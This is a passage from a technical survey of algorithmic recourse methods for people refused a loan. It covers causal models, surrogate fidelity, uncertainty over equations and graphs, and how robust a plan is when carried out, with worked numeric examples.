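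### Fewest steps and lowest cost

An exhaustive search at each limit guarantees the fewest steps, but only for a given way of counting them. The applicant with the family loan has a path with one transition that requires two direct actions, and the number of actions is closer to what she would care about.

The path with the fewest steps may still not have the lowest cost. Suppose that the original loan applicant finds each extra dollar harder to come by than the last, so that effort grows with the square of the change:

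$$\text{cost} = \left(\frac{\text{raise}}{10{,}000}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\text{deposit}}{5{,}000}\right)^2.$$

With three tenths of any raise going into savings as before, she has these options:

| Plan | Direct actions | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise of 10,000 | 1 | 225,000 | 1 |
| Deposit of 5,000 | 1 | 225,000 | 1 |
| Raise of 5,000 and deposit of 2,500 | 2 | 225,000 | 0.5 |

A search that starts with a limit of one stops at one of the first two plans and never considers the third, which takes half the effort.

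*P2C* avoids this by first choosing the goal state with the lowest cost, but that cost may not reflect the effort of getting there. Suppose a certificate would qualify someone for a loan, but the only college that offers it is in another city. She moves away, takes the course and moves back. Her address is the same at the beginning and the end, so a cost that compares the two states leaves out both moves. Another goal state might have a higher cost by this measure but take less effort to reach. There may also be no permitted path to the chosen state, in which case the search must try the next candidate to remain complete.

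A standard way to find the lowest-cost path is to keep extending the unfinished path with the lowest cost so far. If no action has a negative cost, the first path selected for extension that already reaches a goal is optimal, because every other unfinished path already costs at least as much. The A* search of Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez uses bounds to get the same kind of guarantee with less work. These guarantees, like the cost theorem of Karimi and colleagues, hold only for the cost function and causal model that the modeller supplied.

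### The surrogate and the lender's model

When the lender's model is not rule-based, CoGS trains FOLD-SE on that model's predictions to produce a rule-based surrogate. The surrogate's rules define the goal set, so the soundness theorem applies to states that the surrogate accepts. Yet Dasgupta and colleagues write in *MC3G* that counterfactuals from the surrogate also produce a favourable outcome in the original model.

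How far this is true depends partly on fidelity, the percentage of cases in which the surrogate and the original model agree. Dasgupta and colleagues measured fidelity on four datasets for four kinds of model, including gradient boosting, which adds up the results of many small decision trees.

| Original model | Adult | German credit | Cars | Mushrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 93.2 | 81.5 | 91.6 | 99.6 |
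| Gradient boosting | 95.9 | 81.6 | 97.2 | 99.6 |
| Random forest | 90.3 | 85.1 | 94.3 | 99.6 |
| Logistic regression | 94.0 | 82.5 | 95.4 | 99.6 |

Fidelity is an average over people in the dataset, but the search chooses the last state of each path. A fidelity of 82 percent on the German data therefore does not imply that 82 percent of paths end in a state that the original model accepts.

Suppose John's bank requires a balance of 62,000 dollars, but the surrogate has learned a threshold of 60,000. If one customer in fifty has a balance between the two figures and the models otherwise agree, fidelity is 98 percent. A search for the smallest change nevertheless sends everyone whose balance is too low to exactly 60,000, and the bank refuses them all. Searches are prone to this problem because they look for the easiest state the surrogate accepts, and wherever the surrogate is too lenient,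 acceptance looks easier than it is.

Fidelity also combines two kinds of disagreement, and only cases that the surrogate accepts and the original model refuses matter for the end of a path. Suppose a surrogate for Adult agrees with its model on 93 percent of people and places 20 percent in the higher income group. If the surrogate wrongly accepts all of the remaining 7 percent, 35 percent of its favourable answers are wrong. If it wrongly refuses all of them, none are. The German figures are harder still to interpret, because good ratings greatly outnumber bad ones in that dataset. A rule that rated everybody as good would already agree with the model on every customer the model rates as good.

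A simple remedy is to run the last state through the lender's model before giving the advice. CoGS needs that model's predictions to train the surrogate, so anyone using CoGS should usually be able to make one more query. If the model rejects that state, the search can continue. When the path ends in a range, such as a balance of at least 60,000, the check has to use the exact amount John plans to save, since acceptance at 70,000 does not prove acceptance at 60,000. The main results for CoGS include fidelity but not how often the original model accepted the last state of a path.

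### Two causal models that fit the same data

Checking the last state is useful only if the person actually reaches it. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, by Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, proves that no amount or type of data is generally enough to guarantee recourse without knowledge of the true structural equations, unless the features that a person acts on have no descendants.

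Their proof uses two causal models, A and B, with three features each. The noise terms are independent and have the same distributions in both models. $U_1$ and $U_2$ are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and $U_3$ is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to $K$. The first two equations are also the same:

$$X_1 := U_1, \qquad X_2 := X_1(1 - U_2).$$

The third feature depends on whether the first two are equal:

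$$X_3 := \begin{cases} X_1 & \text{if } X_1 \neq X_2 \text{ and } U_3 > 0, \\ X_2 & \text{if } X_1 \neq X_2 \text{ and } U_3 = 0, \\ U_3 \text{ in model A}, \;\; K - U_3 \text{ in model B} & \text{if } X_1 = X_2. \end{cases}$$

The models differ only in the last line, but $U_3$ and $K - U_3$ are each equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to $K$. So for any given values of $X_1$ and $X_2$, $X_3$ has the same distribution in both models, whether those values arose naturally or an experimenter set them. Setting $X_3$ removes the only equation that differs. The models therefore agree on all observational data and on the results of every experiment.

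Now take a person whose features are $(1, 0, 0)$, and ask what would happen if she set $X_1$ to 0.

1. Abduction: since $X_1 = 1$, $U_1$ is 1. Since $X_2 = 0$, $U_2$ is 1. The first two features differ, so $X_3$ would be 1 if $U_3$ were above 0. It is 0, so $U_3 = 0$.
2. Action: replace the first equation with $X_1 := 0$.
3. Prediction: $X_2$ is still 0. The first two features are now equal, so $X_3$ is $U_3 = 0$ in model A and $K - U_3 = K$ in model B.

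Her new state is $(0, 0, 0)$ in model A and $(0, 0, K)$ in model B. If $K$ is 10 and a lender accepts anyone whose $X_3$ is at least 5, the same action succeeds in model B and fails in model A.

The next table shows how an experiment can miss such a large difference. It gives the percentage of people starting with $X_1 = 1$ and $X_2 = 0$ whom the lender would accept after $X_1$ changes to 0.

| Present state | Share of the group | Accepted, model A | Accepted, model B |
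|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0, 0)$ | 1 in 11 | 0 | 100 |
| $(1, 0, 1)$ | 10 in 11 | 60 | 50 |
| Whole group | | 54.5 | 54.5 |

An experimenter who sets $X_1$ to 0 sees the resulting $X_3$ but not the $X_3$ the same person would have had otherwise, so the experiment can measure only the last row.

The middle row also shows that the true equations are not always enough to predict the outcome. For someone at $(1, 0, 1)$, abduction shows only that $U_3$ is above 0, so even if she knew that model A was right, she could know only that her chance of success was 60 percent.

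The proof covers only data in which each person appears once. An experimenter could instead record each person's state, set $X_1$ to 0 and measure the same people again. If their noise terms stayed the same, as most recourse methods assume, this would distinguish the two models, because everyone who began at $(1, 0, 0)$ would end with an $X_3$ of 0 under model A and of $K$ under model B. If their noise terms were drawn afresh, the models would make the same predictions about the future, and it would not matter which was true.

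The two models look contrived, but the loan example can be altered in the same way. In its simulated population, the noise in the balance is as likely to be 2,500 dollars above zero as 2,500 below. Suppose that its sign flips above a salary of 80,000:

$$X_2 := \begin{cases} 0.3\,X_1 + U_2 & \text{if } X_1 \leq 80{,}000, \\ 0.3\,X_1 - U_2 & \text{if } X_1 > 80{,}000. \end{cases}$$

At every salary, the distribution of balances is the same as before. But when the applicant gets her raise to 85,000 dollars, her balance is now 23,000 instead of 28,000, so her score is still 200,000 and the bank refuses her again. Hardly anyone would believe that thrifty people become spendthrifts at 80,000 dollars, but that is a judgement about people, which a bank with one record per customer could not have got from its data.

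### What the proposition leaves open

The exception is an action on a feature without descendants, which doesn't require the equations. If the applicant deposits 5,000 dollars, nothing else in the graph changes, so she can predict the result without them. The same would be true in models A and B for someone who could set $X_3$ directly. This still relies on the graph being right about which features have no descendants.

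The words "in general" allow for exceptions. A pair of models is enough to rule out a guarantee that covers every case, but particular cases can still be safe, for example when an action works whichever equations are true. With a salary of 100,000, the applicant would have a balance of 32,500 under the original equation and 27,500 under the altered one, and she would qualify either way. A salary of 225,000 would be enough under any equation that keeps her balance from falling below zero, but the original equation requires only 85,000.

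Another option is to assume that the equations have additive noise with a mean of zero. If that is true and the graph is right, enough data will determine how each feature depends on its parents, and abduction then gives the noise terms exactly. Data can be evidence against this assumption, for example if balances vary more among people with high salaries, but they cannot confirm it, because the altered loan example fits the same data as the original.

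*Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (2025) points out that some researchers instead assume the equations are invertible, an assumption it avoids. Invertibility alone would not help here, because the altered savings equation is invertible too. Also assuming that a higher noise term always means a higher balance would help, because people would then keep their rank when their salary changed. The applicant has a higher balance than about 84 percent of people who earn 75,000. At a salary of 85,000, the same rank corresponds to a balance of 28,000, the original answer.

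Ordinary errors in fitted equations can be as damaging as these exotic alternatives. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues simulated loan applicants with seven features and searched for recommendations using equations estimated from the data. When the decision model was a logistic regression, only 19 percent of the recommendations from linear equations led to acceptance under the true equations, compared with 41 percent from a more flexible fit. When it was a random forest, the figures were 94 and 92 percent. The random forest search used a coarse grid of values, so its recommendations may have overshot the threshold and left a margin for error. The study's probabilistic methods leave such a margin on purpose.

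## Recourse when the causal model is only partly known

To predict what an action will do, a lender needs to know which features affect which, whether any two share a hidden cause, and how large each effect is. The lender may lack any of these. Not knowing the effect sizes is the mildest problem, because the lender can narrow them down from records if the causal graph is right and there are no hidden common causes. If there are hidden common causes, they distort the estimates, and more records of the same kind don't correct this. Without a graph, the lender can't tell which features will respond to an action.

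### Averaging over many possible equations

In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues keep the graph and the assumption of no hidden common causes, but no longer assume that anyone knows the equations. Their first method treats each equation as uncertain. A feature is still a function of its parents plus normally distributed noise, but the function itself is random:

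$$X_i := f_i(\text{pa}_i) + U_i, \qquad \text{with } f_i \text{ drawn from } \mathcal{GP}(0, k_i).$$

$\mathcal{GP}$ stands for a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Before any data is used, the distribution covers a wide range of curves, and $k_i$ controls how smooth they are. The bank's records then make curves that pass close to the data more likely. The likely curves are close together at salaries that many customers earn and further apart at salaries that few earn, so predictions for the rarer salaries are less certain.

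For each curve, abduction computes the gap between the applicant's actual balance and the balance the curve gives for her current salary. Prediction adds this gap to the curve's value at her new salary. Over all curves, the results form a normal distribution for her future balance.

The published formula for this distribution adds the uncertainty about her noise term to the uncertainty about the curve at her new salary, as if the two were independent. But if the estimated curve is too high at her present salary, the estimate of her noise term is too low, so for small raises the two errors largely cancel. If her salary did not change, her balance would be certain to stay the same, yet the formula still gives it some spread. The method is therefore a little too cautious about small changes.

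Because the outcome is now a distribution, the search can no longer simply require a favourable decision. The decision model $h$ here returns a number between 0 and 1 and accepts at 0.5, and the problem becomes

$$\min_{a} \; \text{cost}(a; x^F) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[h(X^{\text{SCF}}(a))\right] \geq 0.5 + \gamma \sqrt{\text{Var}\left[h(X^{\text{SCF}}(a))\right]}.$$

The average output has to exceed the threshold by $\gamma$ standard deviations. The lender chooses $\gamma$, and if it is higher, the applicant has to do more but has a better chance of success.

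In the loan example, suppose the bank is unsure what share of a raise people save. Its best estimate is 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Its model's output is 0.5 at a score of 225,000 and rises by 0.01 for every further 1,000 points. The applicant earns $75,000 and is 25,000 points short of 225,000.

| $\gamma$ | Raise | Average output | Standard deviation | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
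| 0 | 10,000 | 0.500 | 0.025 | 50% |
| 1 | 11,100 | 0.528 | 0.028 | 84% |
| 2 | 12,500 | 0.563 | 0.031 | 98% |

A single best estimate would give the recommendation in the first row, which fails half the time. Increasing the effort by a quarter makes failure unlikely.

The link between $\gamma$ and the chance of acceptance is this simple only because the example is linear. In general, an average output of 0.5 does not mean an even chance of acceptance. If an action has a 40 percent chance of producing an output of 0.9 and otherwise produces 0.3, the average is 0.54, but the lender refuses most people who take it.

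### Learning from similar people

The first method still assumes additive, normally distributed noise, which no amount of data can confirm. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues avoid this assumption in their second method by giving up on predicting the individual's own outcome. An action changes only the descendants of the features that the person acts on. The method therefore looks at everyone who shares her values for the non-descendants, and asks how the action would turn out for them on average:

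$$\mathbb{E}_{X_{\text{d}} \mid do(X_I = \theta),\, x^F_{\text{nd}}}\left[h(x^F_{\text{nd}}, \theta, X_{\text{d}})\right] \geq 0.5 + \gamma \sqrt{\text{Var}[h]}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of new values, and the subscripts d and nd mark the descendants and non-descendants.

The lender can't simply look up people who already have the new values. Take someone who plans to get a degree and also put an inheritance in the bank. Graduates with that much in savings tend to be high earners, because high earners save more, but an inheritance does not raise anyone's pay. The method avoids this mistake by predicting each descendant from its own parents only:

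$$p(X_{\text{d}} \mid do(X_I = \theta), x^F_{\text{nd}}) = \prod_{r \in \text{d}} p(X_r \mid \text{pa}_r).$$

Her income then depends on her degree, not her inheritance. If there are no hidden common causes, ordinary records are enough to estimate every factor. The researchers trained neural networks to generate a feature's values from those of its parents.

Plečko and colleagues give an example of the error caused by also holding the descendants at their present values. Four yes-or-no features are all 0, and acceptance needs three of them to be 1. The person sets the first and fourth to 1. The third can become 1 only if the first is 1 and a hidden coin came up heads. The coin's result can't be inferred from her present features, so her true chance of acceptance is one half. Holding the third feature at 0 after the action amounts to assuming tails, which gives a chance of zero. The method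 of similar people fixes only the second feature, which the action cannot affect, and correctly gives one half.

This method ignores what the descendants of the changed features reveal about the individual. In the loan example, the balance depends on the salary, so no feature is left to match on and the comparison group is the whole population. Even if the bank knows that people save exactly 0.3 of a raise, the method with $\gamma = 0$ tells every applicant to reach a salary of 90,000. The original applicant, whose balance is 2,500 dollars higher than her salary predicts, needs only 85,000. An applicant whose balance is 2,500 dollars lower than predicted needs 95,000, so the bank refuses her even after she follows the advice. Raising $\gamma$ to 2 protects nearly everybody, but it increases the recommended salary to 100,000, the same as in the original counterfactual explanation.

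The better method depends partly on whether a person's noise terms stay the same until she reapplies. A modeller can also use different methods for different equations, since each equation is handled separately.

### The experiments of 2020

Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues compared the two methods against linear regression and a more flexible regression, which each produce a single estimate of each equation. They used three simulated systems with three features each, and the simulated loan system with seven. The table gives the percentage of recommendations that led to acceptance under the true equations. Costs are percentages of the features' ranges, and are for the loan system with a logistic regression as the decision model.

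| Method | Linear | Non-linear | Non-additive noise | Loan | Cost, loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 15.8 |
| Linear regression | 100 | 54 | 98 | 19 | 15.4 |
| Flexible regression | 90 | 91 | 70 | 41 | 15.6 |
| Gaussian processes | 100 | 100 | 95 | 100 | 18.0 |
| Similar people | 89 | 98 | 100 | 94 | 23.7 |

In the loan system, linear regression's recommendations cost 15.4 on average, slightly less than the 15.8 for the lowest-cost actions that really work. This may explain why it did so badly there. A search for the lowest cost stops exactly at the threshold, so even a slight overestimate of a downstream benefit leaves the applicant just short. The Gaussian processes succeeded every time, with recommendations that cost 14 percent more than necessary. Using similar people cost 50 percent more than necessary and helped mainly where the noise was not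 additive.

These results are now six years old, and the comparison somewhat favors the new methods because they aimed above the threshold ($\gamma$ was 2 or 2.5), while the single estimates aimed exactly at it. A linear model with a fixed safety margin might have closed much of the gap. The gap was already much smaller when the decision model was a neural network, with linear regression at 80 percent and Gaussian processes at 100 percent.

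### Hidden common causes

Both methods go wrong if a hidden cause, such as parental wealth, affects both salary and savings. A Gaussian process fitted to the records then gives a wrong estimate, with little uncertainty, of how much a raise will add to savings. *Algorithmic Recourse in Partially and Fully Confounded Settings Through Bounding Counterfactual Effects* (von Kügelgen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) replaces the single estimate with lower and upper bounds that hold for every causal model consistent with the graph and the data.

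Their method needs features with a limited number of values. Suppose salary and balance can each be low or high. However complicated the noise is, only four kinds of people are then possible:

| Type | Balance at a low salary | Balance at a high salary |
|---|---|---|
| Never | low | low |
| Rises | low | high |
| Falls | high | low |
| Always | high | high |

The noise term only decides which type a person is. This is the response-function method of Balke and Pearl, from 1994. The unknowns are now the shares $q$ of the population with each combination of types, and the known shares $p$ of people with each combination of features put linear constraints on them. The lower bound is the solution of

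$$\min_{q} \; \mathbb{E}_q\left[h(X^{\text{SCF}}(a))\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad p = Aq,$$

where $A$ is a table of zeros and ones that records which types produce which features. Maximising instead gives the upper bound. Both are linear programs, which standard solvers handle exactly.

Take an applicant whose salary and balance are both low, so that her type is either "never" or "rises". In the records, 20 percent of people with low salaries and 70 percent of people with high salaries have high balances. The bank's model returns 0.3 for a high salary with a low balance and 0.8 if both are high. What a raise would do for people like her depends on what the bank is willing to assume:

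| Assumption | Share whose balance rises | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| Salary and balance may share a hidden cause | 0 to 100% | 0.30 to 0.80 |
| No hidden common cause | 62.5 to 87.5% | 0.61 to 0.74 |
| Also, nobody saves less on higher pay | 62.5% | 0.61 |

If there is no hidden common cause, the lower bound is above 0.5, so the bank can recommend the raise without knowing anything about the equation. But the guarantee covers only the average. At the lower bound, 37.5 percent of people like her would get the raise, still have a low balance and be refused. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point this out and suggest that anyone who wants more certainty bound the worst outcome instead.

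The range in the first row is as wide as possible, and it would be with other numbers too. The records show each person's balance only at her actual salary. If a hidden cause can link salary to type, the records of well-paid people give no information about how a badly paid person would respond to a raise. The same holds for any number of features when every pair may share a hidden cause. The linear program then always assumes the worst values the descendants could take, whatever the data are, so an action passes only if it would work regardless of its downstream effects.

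Useful bounds therefore require knowing that some pairs of features do not share a hidden cause. Von Kügelgen and colleagues give an example with three features, in which the first and third are each confounded with the second but not with each other. The joint distribution of types then splits into factors, which leaves fewer unknowns and generally gives tighter bounds. But the unknowns are now multiplied together, so the problem is no longer a linear program and is much harder to solve. They report only preliminary experiments, in which some actions had a lower bound above 0.5 and partial knowledge usually narrowed the bounds.

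The number of response types is another obstacle. A two-valued feature with three two-valued parents has 256 response types, and a five-valued feature with two five-valued parents has about 3 × 10^17. In 2021 the method was practical only for a handful of features with few values each.

Later work on bounds has not removed these restrictions for recourse. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (Bellot, 2026) still assumes that features take finitely many values, but some features, such as salary, are continuous. *Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) explains why continuous treatments are hard to handle. When records contain few or no people with a given treatment, the outcome could be anything in its range unless one limits how fast the hidden mechanisms can vary. The paper's bounds therefore depend on a limit that someone has to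 choose.

Another option is to calculate how strong a hidden cause would have to be for the advice to fail. *Sensitivity Analysis to Unobserved Confounding with Copula-based Normalizing Flows* (2025) presents a model with a parameter $\rho$ for the assumed strength of the confounding, and reports the average effect at each value of $\rho$. A bank could use this kind of analysis to check the recommended raise of 12,500 dollars, which works if a raise leads people to save at least 0.2 of it. If only an implausibly strong influence of parental wealth could bring that fraction below 0.2, the advice is reasonably safe. However, these are population averages, and the applicant's own savings rate may differ.

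### Several graphs that fit the same data

So far, we have assumed that the causal graph is known. Observational data can rule out many graphs, because each graph implies that certain features are independent given others. But graphs with different arrows can imply the same independences. For example, if salary and balance are the only features, an arrow from salary to balance fits the data as well as the reverse. Graphs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class. They connect the same pairs of features and differ only in the direction of some arrows.

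Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, study recourse when the lender has narrowed the graph down only to such a class. In their example of a mortgage applicant, the data cannot settle whether saving reduces debt or debt prevents saving. In a version with simple numbers, the applicant needs to increase her savings minus her debt by 6 units, and each one-unit improvement in the cause improves the effect by one unit.

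| Action | Effort | Gain if savings affect debt | Gain if debt affects savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise savings by 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Cut debt by 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Set both | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Each action that sets only one feature fails under one of the graphs. Setting both features takes twice the effort in this example, but it works under either graph because hard interventions remove the disputed arrow whichever way it points.

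#### The two algorithms

Li and colleagues fit Gaussian-process equations separately to every candidate graph, using the same records. For graph $G$, the margin $\Delta(a; G)$ is the amount by which the average output of action $a$ exceeds the threshold, including the allowance for uncertainty. Their first algorithm looks for the cheapest action that works under all candidates:

$$\min_a \; \text{cost}(a; x^F) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta(a; G) \geq 0 \;\text{ for every candidate } G.$$

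It goes through the permitted sets of features and, for each, starts from several possible actions and improves them by small steps. To guide the steps it turns each margin into a score $V_G$ between 0 and 1 and combines the scores with a smooth version of the minimum,

$$\tilde{V} = -\frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_{G} e^{-\beta V_G}.$$

With $\beta = 20$, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 combine to about 0.2, whereas their average is 0.67, so the search concentrates on the graph where the action scores lowest. After every step, the algorithm draws new random samples, tests the current action under each graph, and stores the lowest-cost action that has passed so far.

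Sometimes no action is guaranteed to work. If an applicant can change only her savings and the bank looks only at her debt, nothing she does will matter if debt affects savings rather than the reverse. Li and colleagues prove that this problem arises whenever an arrow of unknown direction joins the only feature a person can change to the feature that decides her case, and the model uses nothing else that her action could affect if the arrow points toward the feature she can change.

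Their second algorithm relaxes the requirement. Each graph gets a weight $\pi_G$, with the weights adding up to 1, and the action may fail on graphs with a total weight of at most $\varepsilon$:

$$\sum_G \pi_G \, \mathbf{1}[\Delta(a; G) \geq 0] \geq 1 - \varepsilon.$$

The sum counts successes instead of averaging the model's output, so a large margin under one graph cannot make up for a refusal under another. In a test with three features and known equations, a rule based on the average output found an action for 99 percent of people, but only 4 percent of those actions worked under the true graph.

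#### What happened in the simulations

As the list of candidate causal graphs grows, there may be no action that works under all of them. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a system of 20 features in which a person can change only the central one. They tested 100 invented people. With up to 15 graphs, everyone had an action that worked under all of them. With 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 graphs, the number of people who had one fell to 95, 66, 38, 9 and 0. Exact calculations confirmed that the search had missed nobody. When the action had to work under only 80 percent of the 20 graphs, 95 people had one. The researchers chose the decision model and the order of the graphs to produce this decline, so the result shows only that such a decline can happen.

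The main experiments used 1,000 refused people in each setting and only 128 records to fit the equations. The researchers also ran the search on one candidate graph picked at random. Each cell of the table gives the number of people who received a recommendation, then the number whose recommendation worked under the true model. For the last column, a recommendation had to work on 80 percent of the graphs for the chains, in which each feature directly affects only the next, and on half of them for the loans.

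| Setting | One random graph | All graphs | Part of the graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 features | 945 / 557 | 906 / 896 | 925 / 882 |
| Chain of 10 features | 683 / 367 | 548 / 507 | 688 / 349 |
| Chain of 20 features | 433 / 181 | 341 / 251 | 436 / 184 |
| Loan, 4 graphs | 946 / 912 | 937 / 925 | 937 / 909 |
| Loan, 4 graphs, savings off limits | 240 / 199 | 200 / 186 | 225 / 191 |
| Loan, 8 graphs, savings off limits | 143 / 121 | 19 / 17 | 202 / 186 |

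On the chains, requiring an action to work under every graph helped more people, even though it gave plans to fewer. With 20 features, this rule gave 90 people plans that failed, compared with 252 for a random graph and 252 for the relaxed rule. The relaxed rule allowed an action to fail under four of the 20 graphs, and the true graph could be one of those four. Among people for whom both algorithms found a plan, the stricter algorithm's plans had about 30 percent higher cost.

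The loan results favour the relaxed rule when people have few options. The eight-graph version adds the possibility that savings affect income rather than income affecting savings. If applicants cannot add to their savings directly, this addition cuts the number with a fully robust action from 200 to 19. The relaxed rule found working plans for 186 people, while the strict rule found them for 17. A lender that adds far-fetched graphs to be careful may therefore have no action to recommend to most applicants.

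#### What the check guarantees

Both algorithms recommend only actions that pass a sampling test under the candidate graphs and their fitted equations. Li and colleagues say that passing this test is not a calibrated statistical guarantee. The search tests many actions with 64 samples each and keeps the lowest-cost one that passes, which favours actions that passed by chance. When they retested the strict algorithm's recommendations for the 20-feature chain with 512 new samples, only 229 of 341 passed again under every graph.

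Passing such a retest is weak evidence that a recommendation will work in reality. All 436 recommendations from the relaxed rule met its weaker requirement again in the retest, but only 184 worked under the true model. Errors in the equations also cause recommendations to fail. In a system where the algorithm had the correct graph, 65 percent of recommendations worked when it used linear equations and 99 percent when it used Gaussian processes.

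Badly chosen weights can also lead to recommendations that fail. In a separate test with 500 people and a required weight of 80 percent, equal weights produced 205 recommendations, of which 162 worked. Putting most of the weight on one wrong but optimistic graph produced 258 recommendations, of which 38 worked. The researchers picked that graph to be as misleading as possible, but a lender that benefits from appearing helpful might gradually give optimistic graphs more weight without anyone intending it.

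The method assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that the supplied class contains the true graph, but a class estimated from a small set of records may not contain it. The algorithms fit and test every graph in the class, and the number of graphs can grow exponentially with the number of undecided arrows. The chains avoid this problem because a chain of 20 features has only 20 candidate graphs. A recommendation for a chain of that size took about four seconds per person.

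#### Other work on disputed graphs

Li and colleagues know of no other recourse method that allows for an uncertain graph. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (July 2026) takes the causal model as given and leaves uncertainty about the graph to future research.

Research on fairness has gone further with partly known causal graphs, and Li and colleagues review three examples from 2026. Valério and colleagues search for a graph repeatedly on resampled data and fit linear equations to every resulting graph. Singh and colleagues weight each graph by how well it fits. Chikahara groups features into clusters and learns a coarser graph, which has fewer edge directions to determine. Resampling would suit recourse well because how often each graph appears could serve as its weight in the relaxed rule.

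*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) deals with an unknown graph and hidden common causes together. It learns a class of graphs with FCI, an algorithm that allows for hidden causes, and computes bounds on the fairness measure, but only for features with finitely many values. Auditing fairness is easier than finding recourse, because an audit evaluates a fixed model, while recourse requires searching for an action that works for one person.

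### Does causal recourse ask for too much?

Critics of causal recourse, including some who work on it, object that it depends on knowledge nobody has. Plečko and colleagues call the demand for a complete causal model too strict for most practical uses. Kaddour and colleagues note that many causal assumptions can't be tested with the available data, and some can't be tested with any data. A bank that doesn't know how much of a raise its customers save, let alone whether debt prevents saving, might reasonably prefer a method that needs no causal model.

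Defenders of causal recourse usually argue that no method avoids causal assumptions. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that ordinary counterfactual explanations rest on the causal assumption that people can change any feature without affecting the others. Plečko and colleagues make the same point with the example of income and spending, where treating the features as independent means assuming that income has no effect on spending, which is usually false. A causal graph at least makes such assumptions explicit, so an applicant or a regulator can dispute them.

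This is a good argument that leaving out the causal model is not neutral, but it does not show that a guessed model gives better advice than assuming no effects. Suppose the bank believes that people save 0.4 of a raise when they really save 0.3. It tells the applicant to earn $8,333 more, and she ends up about 4,200 points short. The explanation that ignored the raise's effect on her savings would have worked. But in the spending example, where the downstream effect hurts the applicant, even a rough causal model would have been better than none.

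Neither study's experiments show how causal recourse compares with simpler advice when the graph is wrong. The 2020 study left out non-causal methods because it was unclear whether they should let the downstream features change and at what cost. Li and colleagues always included the true graph among the candidate graphs.

But useful advice often needs much less than a complete model. To know that a raise of $25,000 is enough, the bank only has to know that higher pay does not reduce savings. To recommend $12,500, it has to know that people save at least a fifth of a raise. Li and colleagues recommend telling people under which graphs a plan would fail, and a bank could also tell them under which assumptions about savings it would fail. An applicant who reads that a $12,500 raise is enough if she saves at least a fifth of it can check that against her own habits, which she knows better than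 the bank does.

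## Whether a plan still works when it is carried out

The applicant may know how much of a raise she usually saves, but she can't check everything the bank's advice relies on. The advice assumes that she carries out each step exactly, that the bank recorded her features correctly, and that the economy, the bank's model and her other circumstances stay the same until she reapplies.

### Steps that fall short

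A lowest-cost recommendation usually brings a person just to the threshold, as the applicant's raise of 10,000 dollars does. If her raise is only 9,000 dollars, she also saves 300 dollars less, and her score falls 2,500 points short.

When errors are as likely to hurt as to help, about half of the plans that only just reach the goal should fail. In *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) added random errors to recommendations from the method of Wachter and colleagues. Of these recommendations, 50 percent failed on the German credit and Adult datasets, and 47 percent failed on COMPAS.

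Their own method, ROSE, plans for errors that build up over several steps. After each action $a_i$ it adds a random error with variance

$$\sigma_i^2 = \frac{\|a_i\|}{u}\,\sigma^2,$$

where $u$ is the size of a standard action and $\sigma^2$ is the variance for an action of that size. An action four times as large therefore has a typical error twice as large. Errors that lead to common combinations of features are more likely than errors that lead to rare ones, and each action starts from wherever the last one really ended. ROSE trains a policy by trial and error, as FastAR does, but gives the large reward only if fewer than a quarter of simulated attempts fail.

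The table compares the two methods when errors build up in this way. A plan's size is the total change across all features, with each feature scaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Failures, FastAR (%) | Failures, ROSE (%) | Size of plan, FastAR | Size of plan, ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 51 | 23 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Adult | 51 | 4 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| COMPAS | 5 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

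On the Adult dataset, the plans more than doubled in size, but nearly all of them worked. Bigger plans are not always safer, though. On the German credit dataset, PROBE, which guards against a single error at the end, produced much bigger plans (1.38), and 70 percent of them failed because bigger changes also led to bigger errors.

On the German credit dataset, ROSE found a plan for only 71 percent of people. If the failure rates cover only people who received a plan, ROSE's plans worked for about 55 percent of everyone who asked for one, compared with 68 percent for DiCE, an older method that makes no allowance for errors. DiCE's plans required changes about twice as large as ROSE's.

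Xuan and colleagues simulated all the errors and chose their size. They also used no causal model, so a smaller raise than planned lowers the salary in their simulation but not the savings. Everyone in the test follows the original list of actions to the end, even after something has gone wrong. A real applicant who got 9,000 instead of 10,000 could save another 500 dollars and still qualify. Checking progress and correcting it is often the easiest way to protect a plan against small errors.

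Corrections can take a lot of effort, however, and SafeAR, the method of Wu, Sharma and colleagues, takes that risk into account. Suppose one policy always takes 6 units of effort, and another takes 4 in nine cases out of ten and 20 in the tenth. The second takes less on average, at 5.6, but someone who couldn't manage 20 may sensibly prefer the first. SafeAR compares policies by two measures from finance. Value at risk is the amount of effort that the person will exceed only with some small, chosen probability. Conditional value at risk is the average effort in the worst cases, which for the worst tenth is 6 under the first policy and 20 under the second. Both measures need realistic probabilities for each outcome, but few people know, for example, their chance of a promotion.

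### Errors in the applicant's record

The plan can also start from the wrong place. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proposed in 2022 that a recommendation should work for everyone who is close to the person on record. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, restate this as a search for the cheapest action that still leads to acceptance from every state in the set

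$$B(x) = \{\, x^{\text{SCF}}(\Delta) : \|\Delta\| \leq \epsilon \,\}.$$

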